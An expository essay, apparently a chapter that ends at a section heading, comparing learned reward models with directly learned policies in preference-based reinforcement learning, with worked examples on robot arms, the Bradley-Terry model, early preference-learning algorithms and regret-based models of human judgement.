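# Learned reward models and directly learned policies: which can be reused and inspected

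## Reward functions, policies and the case for learning the reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. It suits tasks that people find easier to judge than to specify, such as tidying a room or writing a helpful answer. A developer can use these judgements to learn a reward function, which scores behaviour, and then search for behaviour that scores well. Alternatively, the developer can adjust the machine's policy, its rule for choosing actions, until it matches the judgements, without learning a reward function. Many researchers prefer to learn the reward. They argue that people can reuse a reward function when circumstances change and check it for mistakes, and that a directly learned policy offers nothing comparable.

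The owner of a robot arm that carries a full glass of water across a table wants the glass upright, the motion smooth and the water well away from the laptop. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) trained two robots on chores of this kind. Users corrected the robot's paths instead of demonstrating a perfect one, which is hard to do with a seven-jointed arm. The robot proposed several paths on a screen, and the user either picked one that was better than the robot's top-ranked path or took hold of the arm and moved a single point of the path. Each correction amounts to a preference for one path over another. The robot used these preferences to adjust the weights in a score for paths, then proposed paths again.

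Suppose someone then moves the laptop to where the fruit bowl was. A robot that had memorised its movements would carry the water over the keyboard. A robot with a score can generate new paths and rank them, because the score depends on the properties of the objects, such as whether they are liquid, fragile or electronic, and on how close the path comes to them. Jain and colleagues tested this across 35 household and 16 grocery-checkout tasks, changing the object that the robot carried, the surroundings, or both. Robots with earlier feedback from similar tasks initially ranked paths better than robots without it, but the gap closed as feedback on the new task came in. Changing both the object and the surroundings was harder than changing either alone. The result is encouraging for reuse, but the study compared the method with planners that ignored preferences or followed hand-written ones,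 and with another method for learning a score. It did not include a directly trained policy, so it leaves open how well one would have handled the rearranged table.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines its terms as follows. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the glass and the laptop. An action $a$ is something the robot can do in that state, such as sending a command to a motor. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. A trajectory $\tau$ is the resulting sequence of states and actions, here from when the robot lifts the glass to when it sets it down. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$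 gives the probability of each action in each state.

The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number for a single step, and it takes no account of what happens afterwards. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) reports that methods that learn from comparisons of whole trajectories set $\gamma$ to 1, so that the person comparing two trajectories doesn't have to account for discounting.

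Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. That policy depends on the reward and also on the dynamics, because a good action is one that leads somewhere good. If a joint wears out and the same command moves the arm less far than before, the best commands change even though the owner's wishes have not. (A rearranged table is a slightly different problem. The arm responds to commands as it always did, but the robot finds itself in states that it has not met.)

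### From comparisons to scores

A pairwise comparison records that a person preferred trajectory A to trajectory B, which we can write $A \succ B$. It does not record by how much. To get from such records to numbers, most methods assume a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability of preferring A is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(B)-R(A)\big)}$$

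Suppose each step earns a reward of 0 if the glass is level and clear of the laptop, −0.5 if it tilts, and −1 if it passes over the laptop. Carry A tilts the glass for two steps, so its return is −1. Carry B keeps the glass level but crosses the laptop for three steps, so its return is −3. The difference is 2, so under the model the probability that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. If the two returns were equal, the probability would be 50%.

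Learning reverses this calculation. The returns are unknown, so the learner adjusts the parameters of the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the person chose A in the example, the penalty for that record (the negative logarithm of its probability) is about 0.13, and there is little to correct. If the person chose B, the penalty is about 2.13, and the learner shifts the rewards to narrow the gap or reverse it. Because the model assigns a probability to each choice, it can tolerate some careless or inconsistent ones.

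The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so returns of 99 and 97 would also have given 88%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

A reward function is one of several things a learner can extract from comparisons. Wirth and colleagues sort the methods by whether they learn a policy, a preference model or a utility function. A method that learns a policy searches for one whose behaviour agrees with the recorded preferences. A preference model predicts which of two actions in the same state the person would favour. It orders the actions but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. To choose an action, the machine can count each pairwise prediction as a vote and take the action with the most votes. A utility function gives each alternative a number. The term covers any learned score, whether of a state, a step or a whole trajectory,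 so it includes both learned reward functions and the path score of Jain and colleagues.

All of these methods produce a policy, but they differ in what else they produce. Wirth and colleagues describe preference models and utility functions as surrogates, meaning that the learner builds them first and then derives the policy from them. They point out that the learner can use a utility function to evaluate new trajectories without asking the person again. But any error in the estimated utility can carry over into the policy.

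### The same terms in language models

The same terms apply to language models with some adjustment. The prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The person compares two responses to the same prompt. A reward model, usually a second neural network, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The Bradley-Terry formula applies to these numbers as it does to the returns of two carries. One can also treat each word or fragment of a word as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and the dynamics are trivial because the chosen word or fragment is added to the end of the text.

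In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book about language models, Lambert puts human preferences at the centre of the process, as both what developers try to model and the source of their training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, hardly anyone used direct policy learning for a long time, and interest revived mainly through work on language models.

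The equivalent of the rearranged table is less obvious here. The closest equivalents are kinds of prompts that the people who made the comparisons never saw, and a new language model that a developer wants to train towards the same preferences.

### Where the argument comes from

Writers usually cite Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) for the claim that it is better to learn a reward than a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as recordings of a skilled driver. Ng and Russell call the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). The claim is a starting assumption more than a finding, and slides for a McGill University course (2024) list it as a presupposition.

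A reward function can describe a task more succinctly than a policy. In one of the example problems in Ng and Russell's paper, only one state has a reward, so a location and a number describe the whole task, while a policy must specify an action for every state.

Robustness and transferability concern what happens when the environment changes, and a result from the same paper shows what is at stake. Take a problem with finitely many states, and suppose that the policy chooses action $a_1$ everywhere. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state, and $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. Ng and Russell proved that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

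$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ lists the expected return from each state if the machine keeps to its policy. The first bracket compares where $a_1$ leads with where $a$ leads. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, $a_1$ leads to an expected return at least as high as that of any other action. Rewards and dynamics are separate quantities in the inequality, so the tables $P$ can change while $R$ stays the same. The inequality may then fail, which means the old policy is no longer the best one, but $R$ still describes what is desirable, and a developer can compute a new policy from it.

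Many different reward functions satisfy this inequality for a given policy, a problem central to Ng and Russell's paper. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies it, because then no action is worse than any other. Observed behaviour narrows down the reward without determining it, so Ng and Russell had to add rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

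In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the transfer argument in more practical terms and credit it to Russell. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable because there is no straightforward way to revise it, whereas the reward function still applies. They add that if new states appear, the developer probably only needs to extend the reward function to cover them, but would have to discard the policy if those states are important.

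Ng and Russell were writing about learning from demonstrations, but their claim is about reward functions in general, so it also covers those learned from comparisons. Writers on preference learning have adopted it. Wirth and colleagues call a reward function a transferable and compact definition of the task, but they also warn that small changes in it can produce very different behaviour.

### The argument in five premises

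The case for learning the reward from comparisons combines a claim about reuse with a claim about inspection. Set out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Reward can be separated from the dynamics.
2. A learned reward is good enough to optimise again.
3. A directly learned policy leaves no equivalent object behind.
4. People can examine a learned reward for faults.
5. Faults in the reward are evidence about the policy trained on it.

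A Markov decision process defines the reward separately from the dynamics, but the argument for learning the reward requires this separation to hold for learned rewards too. Wirth and colleagues claim that a utility function that scores single steps is "independent of the system dynamics" and therefore easy to transfer between domains. If so, comparisons made while the robot's joints were new should yield a reward that still describes a good carry after the joints have worn.

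A reward that does not depend on the environment's dynamics can still be a poor guide. Optimising it again means training a new policy on it, often from scratch, while the reward stays fixed. The new policy may reach situations that appeared in none of the comparisons, and the reward has to score those sensibly too. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the learner fits the reward function to predict choices between trajectories but then uses it to train an agent, and that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies.

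Reuse and inspection are reasons to prefer learning a reward only if direct policy learning offers no equivalent. A policy gives the probability of tilting the wrist in a certain state. It does not show whether tilting is bad in itself or merely unhelpful on the way to this particular shelf, and an arm with different joints could not run it. The word "equivalent" matters because a policy trained with DPO does imply a reward function, which can be computed from its probabilities and those of a reference policy.

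Kaufmann and colleagues say that one benefit of learning a reward model separately is that it can be evaluated in isolation. A developer could also read the scoring function of Jain and colleagues directly, because it has specific weights for a liquid that passes near or above an electronic device. If those weights were close to zero, the robot would have failed to learn to keep water away from laptops. A neural network has no such labelled weights, so the developer has to probe it, for example by comparing its scores for two carrying motions that are identical except that one passes over the laptop.

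A fault that the developer finds in the reward function matters in practice only if it affects what the robot does, and the last premise is that it will. A robot whose score ignores laptops will probably carry water over one sooner or later, though it might not, because the planner may never propose such a path or every path that crosses the laptop may score badly for some unrelated reason. A faultless reward function doesn't guarantee good behavior either, since the robot can still spill the water if its training stopped before it had learned to hold the glass level.

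## What early preference learners kept after training

We can test the claim that a directly learned policy leaves behind no equivalent of a reward function by looking at what the algorithms had stored when training ended. Before deep networks reached this field, researchers had tried learning a policy, a preference model and a utility function from comparisons. Their algorithms are simple enough to trace from the expert's first answer to the final stored numbers.

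### A distribution over policies

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a way to train policies from comparisons without estimating a reward. Each policy is a list of parameters $\theta$, and the algorithm maintains a probability distribution over these lists, starting from a bell curve that favours small values. It shows an expert two short trajectories that begin in the same state. The expert picks the one that looks more like the desired behaviour, and the algorithm shifts probability towards policies that would explain that choice.

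This requires a measure of how alike two trajectories are, and the developer has to choose it by hand. Wilson and colleagues took the distance between the two states and the distance between the two actions at each step, and added them up. Write $d(\tau,\theta)$ for the expected distance between a trajectory $\tau$ and the trajectories that policy $\theta$ would produce from the same start. The probability that the expert prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is then

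$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_2,\theta)-d(\tau_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, and $\sigma$ sets how often the expert errs. With $\sigma=1$, the expert has an 84% chance of preferring a trajectory that lies one unit closer to the policy's behaviour. The algorithm draws many samples of $\theta$ from the resulting distribution and uses the most probable sample as its policy.

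Wilson and colleagues tried this on four simulated problems: swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. The policies had between 12 and 100 parameters, and the algorithm learned the target policy in all four problems. For the car, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 that the algorithm had selected for how much their answers would probably change the distribution, but for the handstand, 25 random questions were enough.

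The "expert" in these tests was a program that knew the target policy and compared trajectories using the same distance measure the learner used. The tests therefore could not show what happens when a person judges by something else. In the glass-of-water example, a plain distance is the same for a path that strays five centimetres towards the laptop as for one that strays five centimetres away from it. Wirth and colleagues say that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many domains, especially those with many continuous variables, and that defining one takes a lot of domain knowledge.

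When training ends, the developer has a set of sampled policies rather than a single one, and their spread shows how uncertain the learner still is. The formula can also predict the expert's answer about a new pair of trajectories, as the algorithm does when it selects its next question. This form of direct policy learning therefore leaves behind a way to evaluate new behaviour, but only by its resemblance to the target policy. If a box now blocks the old path to the shelf, the formula predicts that the expert will prefer whichever detour stays closer to the old path, even if that detour crosses the laptop.

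### Rankings of policies and votes on actions

Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013, 2014) managed without a distance. In their method, as Wirth and colleagues describe it, the algorithm keeps a pool of candidate policies and runs them in pairs, and the expert says which of the two resulting trajectories is better. The share of comparisons that one policy wins against another estimates its chance of beating it:

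$$P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\tau_i^{\pi_1}\succ\tau_i^{\pi_2}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the trajectory from $\pi_1$ wins and 0 when it loses. The algorithm ranks the pool by these shares. An evolutionary search then generates new parameter lists that are more likely to win, and the next round of comparisons begins.

An observed share can mislead when $N$ is small. In their earlier survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz explain that the algorithm handles this with a "racing" procedure based on Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the true share lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2N}$ of the observed one with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, 100 comparisons give a margin of about 14 percentage points, so a policy that has won 60 out of 100 may still be the worse of the two. Reducing the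 margin to 10 points takes about 185 comparisons. Racing avoids some of these comparisons by dropping a policy as soon as the bound rules it out.

After training, the developer has the top-ranked policy and a record of which candidate policies beat which. The record applies only to those candidates under the dynamics in which they ran, so it gives no basis for judging any other policy.

Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) learned a preference model instead. Their algorithm samples states. In each state, it tries every available action, follows the current policy from there, and obtains comparisons of the resulting trajectories. If the trajectory that began with action $a$ beats the one that began with $a'$, the algorithm records that $a$ is better than $a'$ in that state. It trains a classifier for each pair of actions (ten classifiers for five actions), and the classifiers' votes determine the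 next policy. The procedure then repeats with that policy.

Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that each preference updates only one pair of actions in one state, so the method needs many evaluations. Their variant applies each comparison to several states by estimating how likely each action is to have caused the expert's preference.

The classifiers that remain after training can recommend actions in states that were not sampled, which makes them more general than a ranking of policies. But each recommendation depends on what would happen afterwards under a particular policy and particular dynamics, so a worn joint in the robot's arm could be enough to make it wrong.

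### Scores for states and paths

Akrour and colleagues (2011, 2012) fitted a utility function. Their algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a trajectory by a list $\mu$ of how much time the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum, $w\cdot\mu$, and a ranking support vector machine finds the weights by solving

$$\min_{w,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+c\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_i-w\cdot\mu_j\ \ge\ 1-\xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

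with one constraint for each recorded preference of trajectory $i$ over trajectory $j$. The preferred trajectory should score at least 1 more than the other, and $\xi_{ij}$ measures any shortfall. Suppose one carry tilts the glass for 20% of the time, another passes over the laptop for 30% of the time, and the owner prefers the first. With weights of −1 for tilting and −2 for the laptop, the scores are −0.2 and −0.6. The gap is 0.4 and the shortfall 0.6. Changing the laptop's weight to −5 widens the gap to 1.3 and removes the shortfall, at the price of a larger $\lVert w\rVert^2$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two.

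An evolutionary search then looks for policies with a high score, and the 2011 version adds a bonus for visiting states that earlier policies missed. The expert compares the new trajectory with the best so far, and the algorithm refits the weights. Training produces one weight per cluster, and these weights are easy to store and apply. However, the algorithm forms the clusters from readings the robot has already had, so a reading unlike any of these has no learned weight of its own. The robot would probably encounter such readings in a new room.

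*An Optimization Approach to Rough Terrain Locomotion* (Zucker, Bagnell and colleagues, 2010) describes work with a four-legged robot called LittleDog. According to Wirth and colleagues, the expert in this method compares states, such as two possible footholds, and the algorithm fits a linear cost function to those comparisons. A planner then searches for a low-cost route across the terrain. The expert can add comparisons involving any state the planner encountered. Because the cost function is separate from the planner, the robot can plan routes over new terrain with the same cost function.

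The robot arms described earlier used a score for whole paths. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, introduced the method, which updates the weights with a single subtraction and addition after each correction:

$$w \leftarrow w+\phi(\bar y)-\phi(y)$$

Here $\phi(y)$ lists the features of the path the robot proposed, and $\phi(\bar y)$ lists those of the user's improved path. Many features concern pairs of properties, such as how far something liquid stays from something electronic. Suppose a user moves one point of the path from 5 to 20 centimetres away from the laptop, and both distances are short enough for the laptop to count. The weight on the distance between liquids and electronics goes up by 15, so the robot will now prefer to keep a bowl of soup away from a radio too.

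Jain and colleagues label a laptop as both electronic and fragile, and a glass table as fragile. Correcting the robot to keep water away from the laptop therefore raises the weight for liquids near fragile things as well as near electronics. The robot then tends to avoid carrying water near the glass table, even if the user doesn't mind. Further corrections can separate the two properties, but until then the score carries over the unintended preference along with the intended one.

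A utility function can score a policy's parameters instead of states or paths. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) trained a robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running, and fitted the score to the parameters of the arm's policy and a description of the situation. Wirth and colleagues report that performance improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 policy updates, though the number of comparisons behind this is unclear. The algorithm can use the score to assess new parameters without moving the arm, which is valuable when every trial takes up a person's time. But this kind of utility function is no more portable than a policy, because the parameters would mean something else on an arm with a different kind of controller, making the score useless there.

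### New objects, rooms and terrain

The manipulator study has the clearest measurements of reuse from this period. Experts rated 2,100 household and 1,300 grocery paths from 1 to 5, and Jain and colleagues used these ratings only to check how well the robots ranked the paths. Their measure, nDCG@3, is a weighted sum of the ratings of the robot's three top-ranked paths, with weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, divided by the same sum for the best possible ranking. If the robot's top three are rated 5, 3 and 4, and the best available are rated 5, 5 and 4, nDCG@3 is about 0.88.

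A planner with hand-written preferences averaged 0.44 on the household tasks. Preferences such as keeping a glass upright were easy to write down, but others, such as not moving heavy objects over fragile ones, were not. Wirth and colleagues report values between 0.66 and 0.92 for the learned score with 20 rounds of feedback, depending on the type of task.

Those values include feedback on the task itself, so they are mainly evidence that the method learns. The evidence for reuse is that feedback from earlier tasks gave the robots a temporary head start on a new one. On this evidence, the learned score saved users some corrections at the beginning but did not change the final result.

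Ranking a fixed set of paths is also a fairly easy test. The robot has to recognise the better paths among those a planner has already generated, and an error in the learned score matters only if it happens to give one of these paths too high a score. Searching for the highest-scoring path among all possible paths would be a harder test. Jain and colleagues say that optimisers that search this way could use the learned score to produce "reasonably good trajectories", but the ranking results do not show whether they would.

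Zucker and colleagues guided the LittleDog robot over a variety of rough terrains and say their learning technique spared them much of the careful engineering of cost functions. Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2011) make the same claim in a longer account, *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion*. Two other groups used the same robot. Kolter and Ng (2010), in *The Stanford LittleDog*, included terrain that the robot "has not seen until run-time". Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues built a system that learned from an expert's demonstrations where to place the feet, using templates of small patches of terrain, and tested it on ground of varying difficulty.

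All of these demonstrations used complete systems in which learning was one component. Zucker and colleagues attribute their system's robustness to replanning the whole trajectory in real time, reflexes, and feedback control. A robot that catches itself when it slips can cross new ground even with a mediocre cost function. The results show that a learned cost can be part of a system that works on varied terrain, but not how much the cost contributed to the success.

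### When the expert has to answer again

Akrour's method learns a utility function, which can score new trajectories without the expert. Its evolutionary search can therefore try hundreds of candidate policies in simulation, score each one and show the expert only the best. Wirth and colleagues regard this as important because human answers are harder to get than trajectories, which a machine can usually generate by itself.

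Policy ranking needs new comparisons for each new pair of policies. A pool of ten policies contains 45 pairs, so 20 comparisons per pair would require 900 answers. Racing reduces that number, but once the search replaces the ten policies, the algorithm cannot use the old answers to rank their successors.

This is a limitation of ranking policies and does not apply to all direct policy learning. Wilson and colleagues multiply together the probabilities of all the answers collected so far:

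$$P(\theta\mid D)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{k}P(\text{answer}_k\mid\theta)$$

The earliest answers still count at the end, whichever policies produced the trajectories. The method can evaluate a new candidate $\theta$ against the whole record $D$ without asking another question, but it needs a simulator to work out what that candidate would do.

Wirth and Fürnkranz trained a chess program on comparisons drawn from the symbols annotators use to mark good and bad positions in databases of professional games. Wirth and colleagues report that the learned score came close to the performance of a near-optimal handmade one, although the best results required 2.12 million preferences and a description of each position in just 15 features. The score estimated the eventual outcome of a position, so it is closer to a value than to a reward. Policy ranking could not have used these annotations, because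 they do not compare games played by its own candidate policies.

Developers who save the recorded comparisons still have them after training, whether they learned a reward model or a policy directly. Someone who had ranked policies could keep the trajectories and the expert's answers and fit a utility function to them years later, which the policy alone would not allow.

Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states, because the expert might be reacting to the start rather than to the behaviour. Preferences between trajectories can therefore show which of two carries was better in the same kitchen, but not whether a clumsy carry in an easy kitchen was better than a careful one in a cluttered kitchen.

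### What direct policy learning avoids

Learning a utility function first adds a source of error. Early in training, the learned score is based on few answers and is often very inaccurate, and Wirth and colleagues warn that an algorithm that optimises it fully may waste effort on poor trajectories. Several methods therefore stop optimising early and ask the expert again. Ranking policies avoids this problem because the expert judges what the policies actually did. The estimates contain sampling error, but the search has no learned score to exploit. It is less clear that Wilson's method avoids the problem, because a badly chosen distance can distort the result as a badly fitted score can.

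Even a utility function that agrees with nearly all the comparisons may produce a bad policy. Wirth and colleagues say that the relation between the two kinds of error is unclear in general, because the policy depends on the dynamics and the utility function does not. They define the policy's own error, for a preference of $\tau_1$ over $\tau_2$, as

$$L(\pi,\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=-\big(P_\pi(\tau_1)-P_\pi(\tau_2)\big)$$

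where $P_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces trajectory $\tau$. Lower is better, so a good policy makes the preferred trajectory likely and the other one unlikely.

Suppose the owner of the robot arm prefers path A to path B in 50 comparisons, B to D in 45, and A to C in five. A utility function that ranks the paths C, A, B, D agrees with 95 of the 100 answers, but the robot then takes path C, which lost every comparison it was in. A utility function that ranks them A, D, B, C agrees with only 55, and the robot takes path A, which won all of its comparisons. The policy's own error, summed over all 100 answers, is −55 for always taking A and +5 for always taking C, so the utility function with the worse fit produces the better policy.

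A utility function that agreed with all 100 answers would also lead to A, and the example has no noise or dynamics, so it shows only that the share of answers a utility function gets right is a poor guide to the resulting policy. Direct methods cannot simply minimise the policy's error either. Wirth and colleagues note that this error is difficult to compute because it depends on the dynamics, so direct methods use a likelihood or a ranking instead. They add that direct policy search usually works for fewer than about a hundred parameters.

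In one setting there is a guarantee for learning a score. Jain and colleagues define regret as the difference, in the user's own unknown score, between the best path and the one that the robot proposed, averaged over $T$ rounds. They prove that its expected value is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the possible improvement that a user's correction achieves on average, and $\xi_t$ is the amount by which round $t$ falls short of that. If users never fall short, four times as many rounds halve the bound. The bound applies to the robot's behaviour, not just the fit of its score, so it connects the two, assuming the user's score is a weighted sum of the chosen features. But it covers only rounds in which the user keeps correcting the robot, so it doesn't apply to a score that the developer freezes and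 uses in another house.

Direct methods also have an advantage when people cannot put two trajectories on the same scale. Suppose one path is quick but tilts the glass slightly, another is slow and steady, and the owner can't rank them. The owner would prefer a slightly quicker version of the first path to the original, but still couldn't rank it against the steady one. If paths the owner can't rank must have equal scores, both quick paths must score the same as the steady path. But the quicker of the two must also score higher than the other, so no set of scores with one number per path can match the owner's judgments.

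Busa-Fekete and colleagues count such pairs as ties, with a 50% chance for each side. A ranking of policies can record these ties without contradiction because it stores results for pairs. Wirth and colleagues found no utility-based method that could return a set of policies representing the different trade-offs, and suggest that a utility with several numbers might do so. However, counting ties can produce an order that the owner never expressed. If each path is treated as a policy and the wins are added up, the quicker path gets 1.5, the steady one 1 and the original quick one 0.5, so the algorithm places the steady path between the other two.

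Comparing policies by their chances of winning can produce a cycle, as Wirth and Fürnkranz observe. For example, suppose three policies each produce one of three trajectories with equal probability, and an expert would score the trajectories 2, 4 and 9 for the first policy, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five out of nine pairings. No policy beats both of the others, even though the expert's preferences between trajectories are consistent. A utility function with the right scores would give all three policies the same average, 5, and so rank them equally.

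## Reward, return, value and advantage as things to learn

A learned utility can rate a single step (reward), a whole trajectory (return), the prospects from a state (value), or the quality of a decision (advantage). Which of these a machine has learned often makes little difference while it stays in its training environment. It matters when someone wants to reuse the score in a changed environment, because only reward is by definition independent of the environment's dynamics.

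Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of utility. A reward-based utility rates an action in a state by its immediate quality. A return-based utility rates a whole trajectory. A value-based utility rates a state by how well things will go from there if the machine acts optimally. The chess program that learned from annotators' symbols has a value-based utility. Later work adds the advantage, which rates an action by how much return the machine gives up by taking it instead of the best one.

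To learn a reward from verdicts on trajectories, the learner has to divide each verdict among the steps. Wirth and colleagues point out that this works only if the expert's judgement breaks down into scores for single steps, and that it can fail when the expert knows something that the learner's description of the state leaves out. Suppose the owner of a robot arm minds a second spill less than the first because the table is already wet. If the state doesn't record whether the table is wet, no single score for a spill will match the owner's judgement of both.

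Unlike a reward that meets this condition, a value-based utility is hard to transfer because it always depends on a particular optimal policy, according to Wirth and colleagues. Whether a return-based utility transfers depends on its inputs, as the earlier examples of scores for paths and for controller settings show.

### A detour on a small map

A machine starts in cell S, has to reach a goal, and receives a reward of −1 for every step. It can go left through cell L1, which takes two steps, or right through R1 and R2, which takes three. It can choose its move only in S.

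The best possible return is −1 from L1, −2 from R1 and −2 from S. Going left from S has an advantage of 0, and going right has an advantage of −1 because it takes one more step. All the other moves are forced, so each is the best available and has an advantage of 0.

Now someone closes the way from L1 to the goal and opens a detour through four new cells, D1 to D4. Going left takes six steps, and going right still takes three.

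| What the developer kept | Left | Right | Choice on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, planned again | −6 | −3 | Right |
| Return, as a count of steps | −6 | −3 | Right |
| Old values of L1 and R1 | −1 | −2 | Left |
| Old advantages, planned again | 0 | −1 | Left |
| Old policy | always | never | Left |

The reward gives the correct answer because the new plan adds up the penalties along the new route. To do this, the reward must penalise steps through D1 to D4, which it has never scored before. A rule of 1 per step covers those cells, but a table of penalties for the old cells would not. The return gives the correct answer here because it counts steps. A list of the two old routes with their old returns would still favour left.

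The old advantages fail even when the developer plans again from scratch. Every step of the detour is a forced move with an advantage of 0, so the left route adds up to 0 and the right route to −1. The machine would therefore take the detour however long it was.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

The developer decides which quantity to fit, but the people making the comparisons may be judging something else. They usually see short clips of behaviour, called segments, and the standard method assumes they favour the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge how good the decisions in a segment were.

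Write $V^*(s)$ for the best expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return if the machine takes action $a$ there and behaves optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage is $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is what its decisions gave away:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

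Both models use the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, but they put different quantities into it:

$$P_{\text{partial return}}(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r-\sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, one segment moves two steps towards the goal, and another moves two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The segment that moves away has a regret of 4, because the machine has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore gives the segment that moves towards the goal a 98% chance of being preferred.

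Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car narrowly avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no scrape, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment simplifies to

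$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_\sigma r+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

The formula still includes the partial return, but it also accounts for how good the situation was at the start and end.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking subjects recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Each step on ordinary road gave −1 and each step on brick gave −2, while a coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1. The subjects first learned these rules, with the rewards presented as dollars, and drove the van themselves. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing subjects who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

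They measured each model's average logarithmic penalty on answers held back from fitting. The penalty was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. This means the models typically gave probabilities of about 54% and 57%, respectively, to the answers that people gave. The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual answers with much confidence.

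Another test in the same study gives clearer evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip. Knox and colleagues selected pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return and found that people's answers still varied with how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

The choice of model also affected the rewards the algorithm learned. From the first 1,437 preferences, the regret-based learner produced a policy that scored 0.999 and the partial-return learner produced one that scored −12.7, on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is random driving. The gap arose because none of these clips ended before its last step, so the partial-return learner could not determine the zero point of its rewards. With the remaining preferences added, both learners reached near-optimal performance from training sets of about 180 or more preferences,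 and the regret-based learner did so more often from smaller sets.

These results come from one simple game whose rules and rewards the subjects had just been taught. Judging by regret requires a person to recognise a good decision, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites separate evidence that people consider the future, from experiments by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which the learned rewards partly reflected rewards still to come.

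### An advantage function under the name of reward

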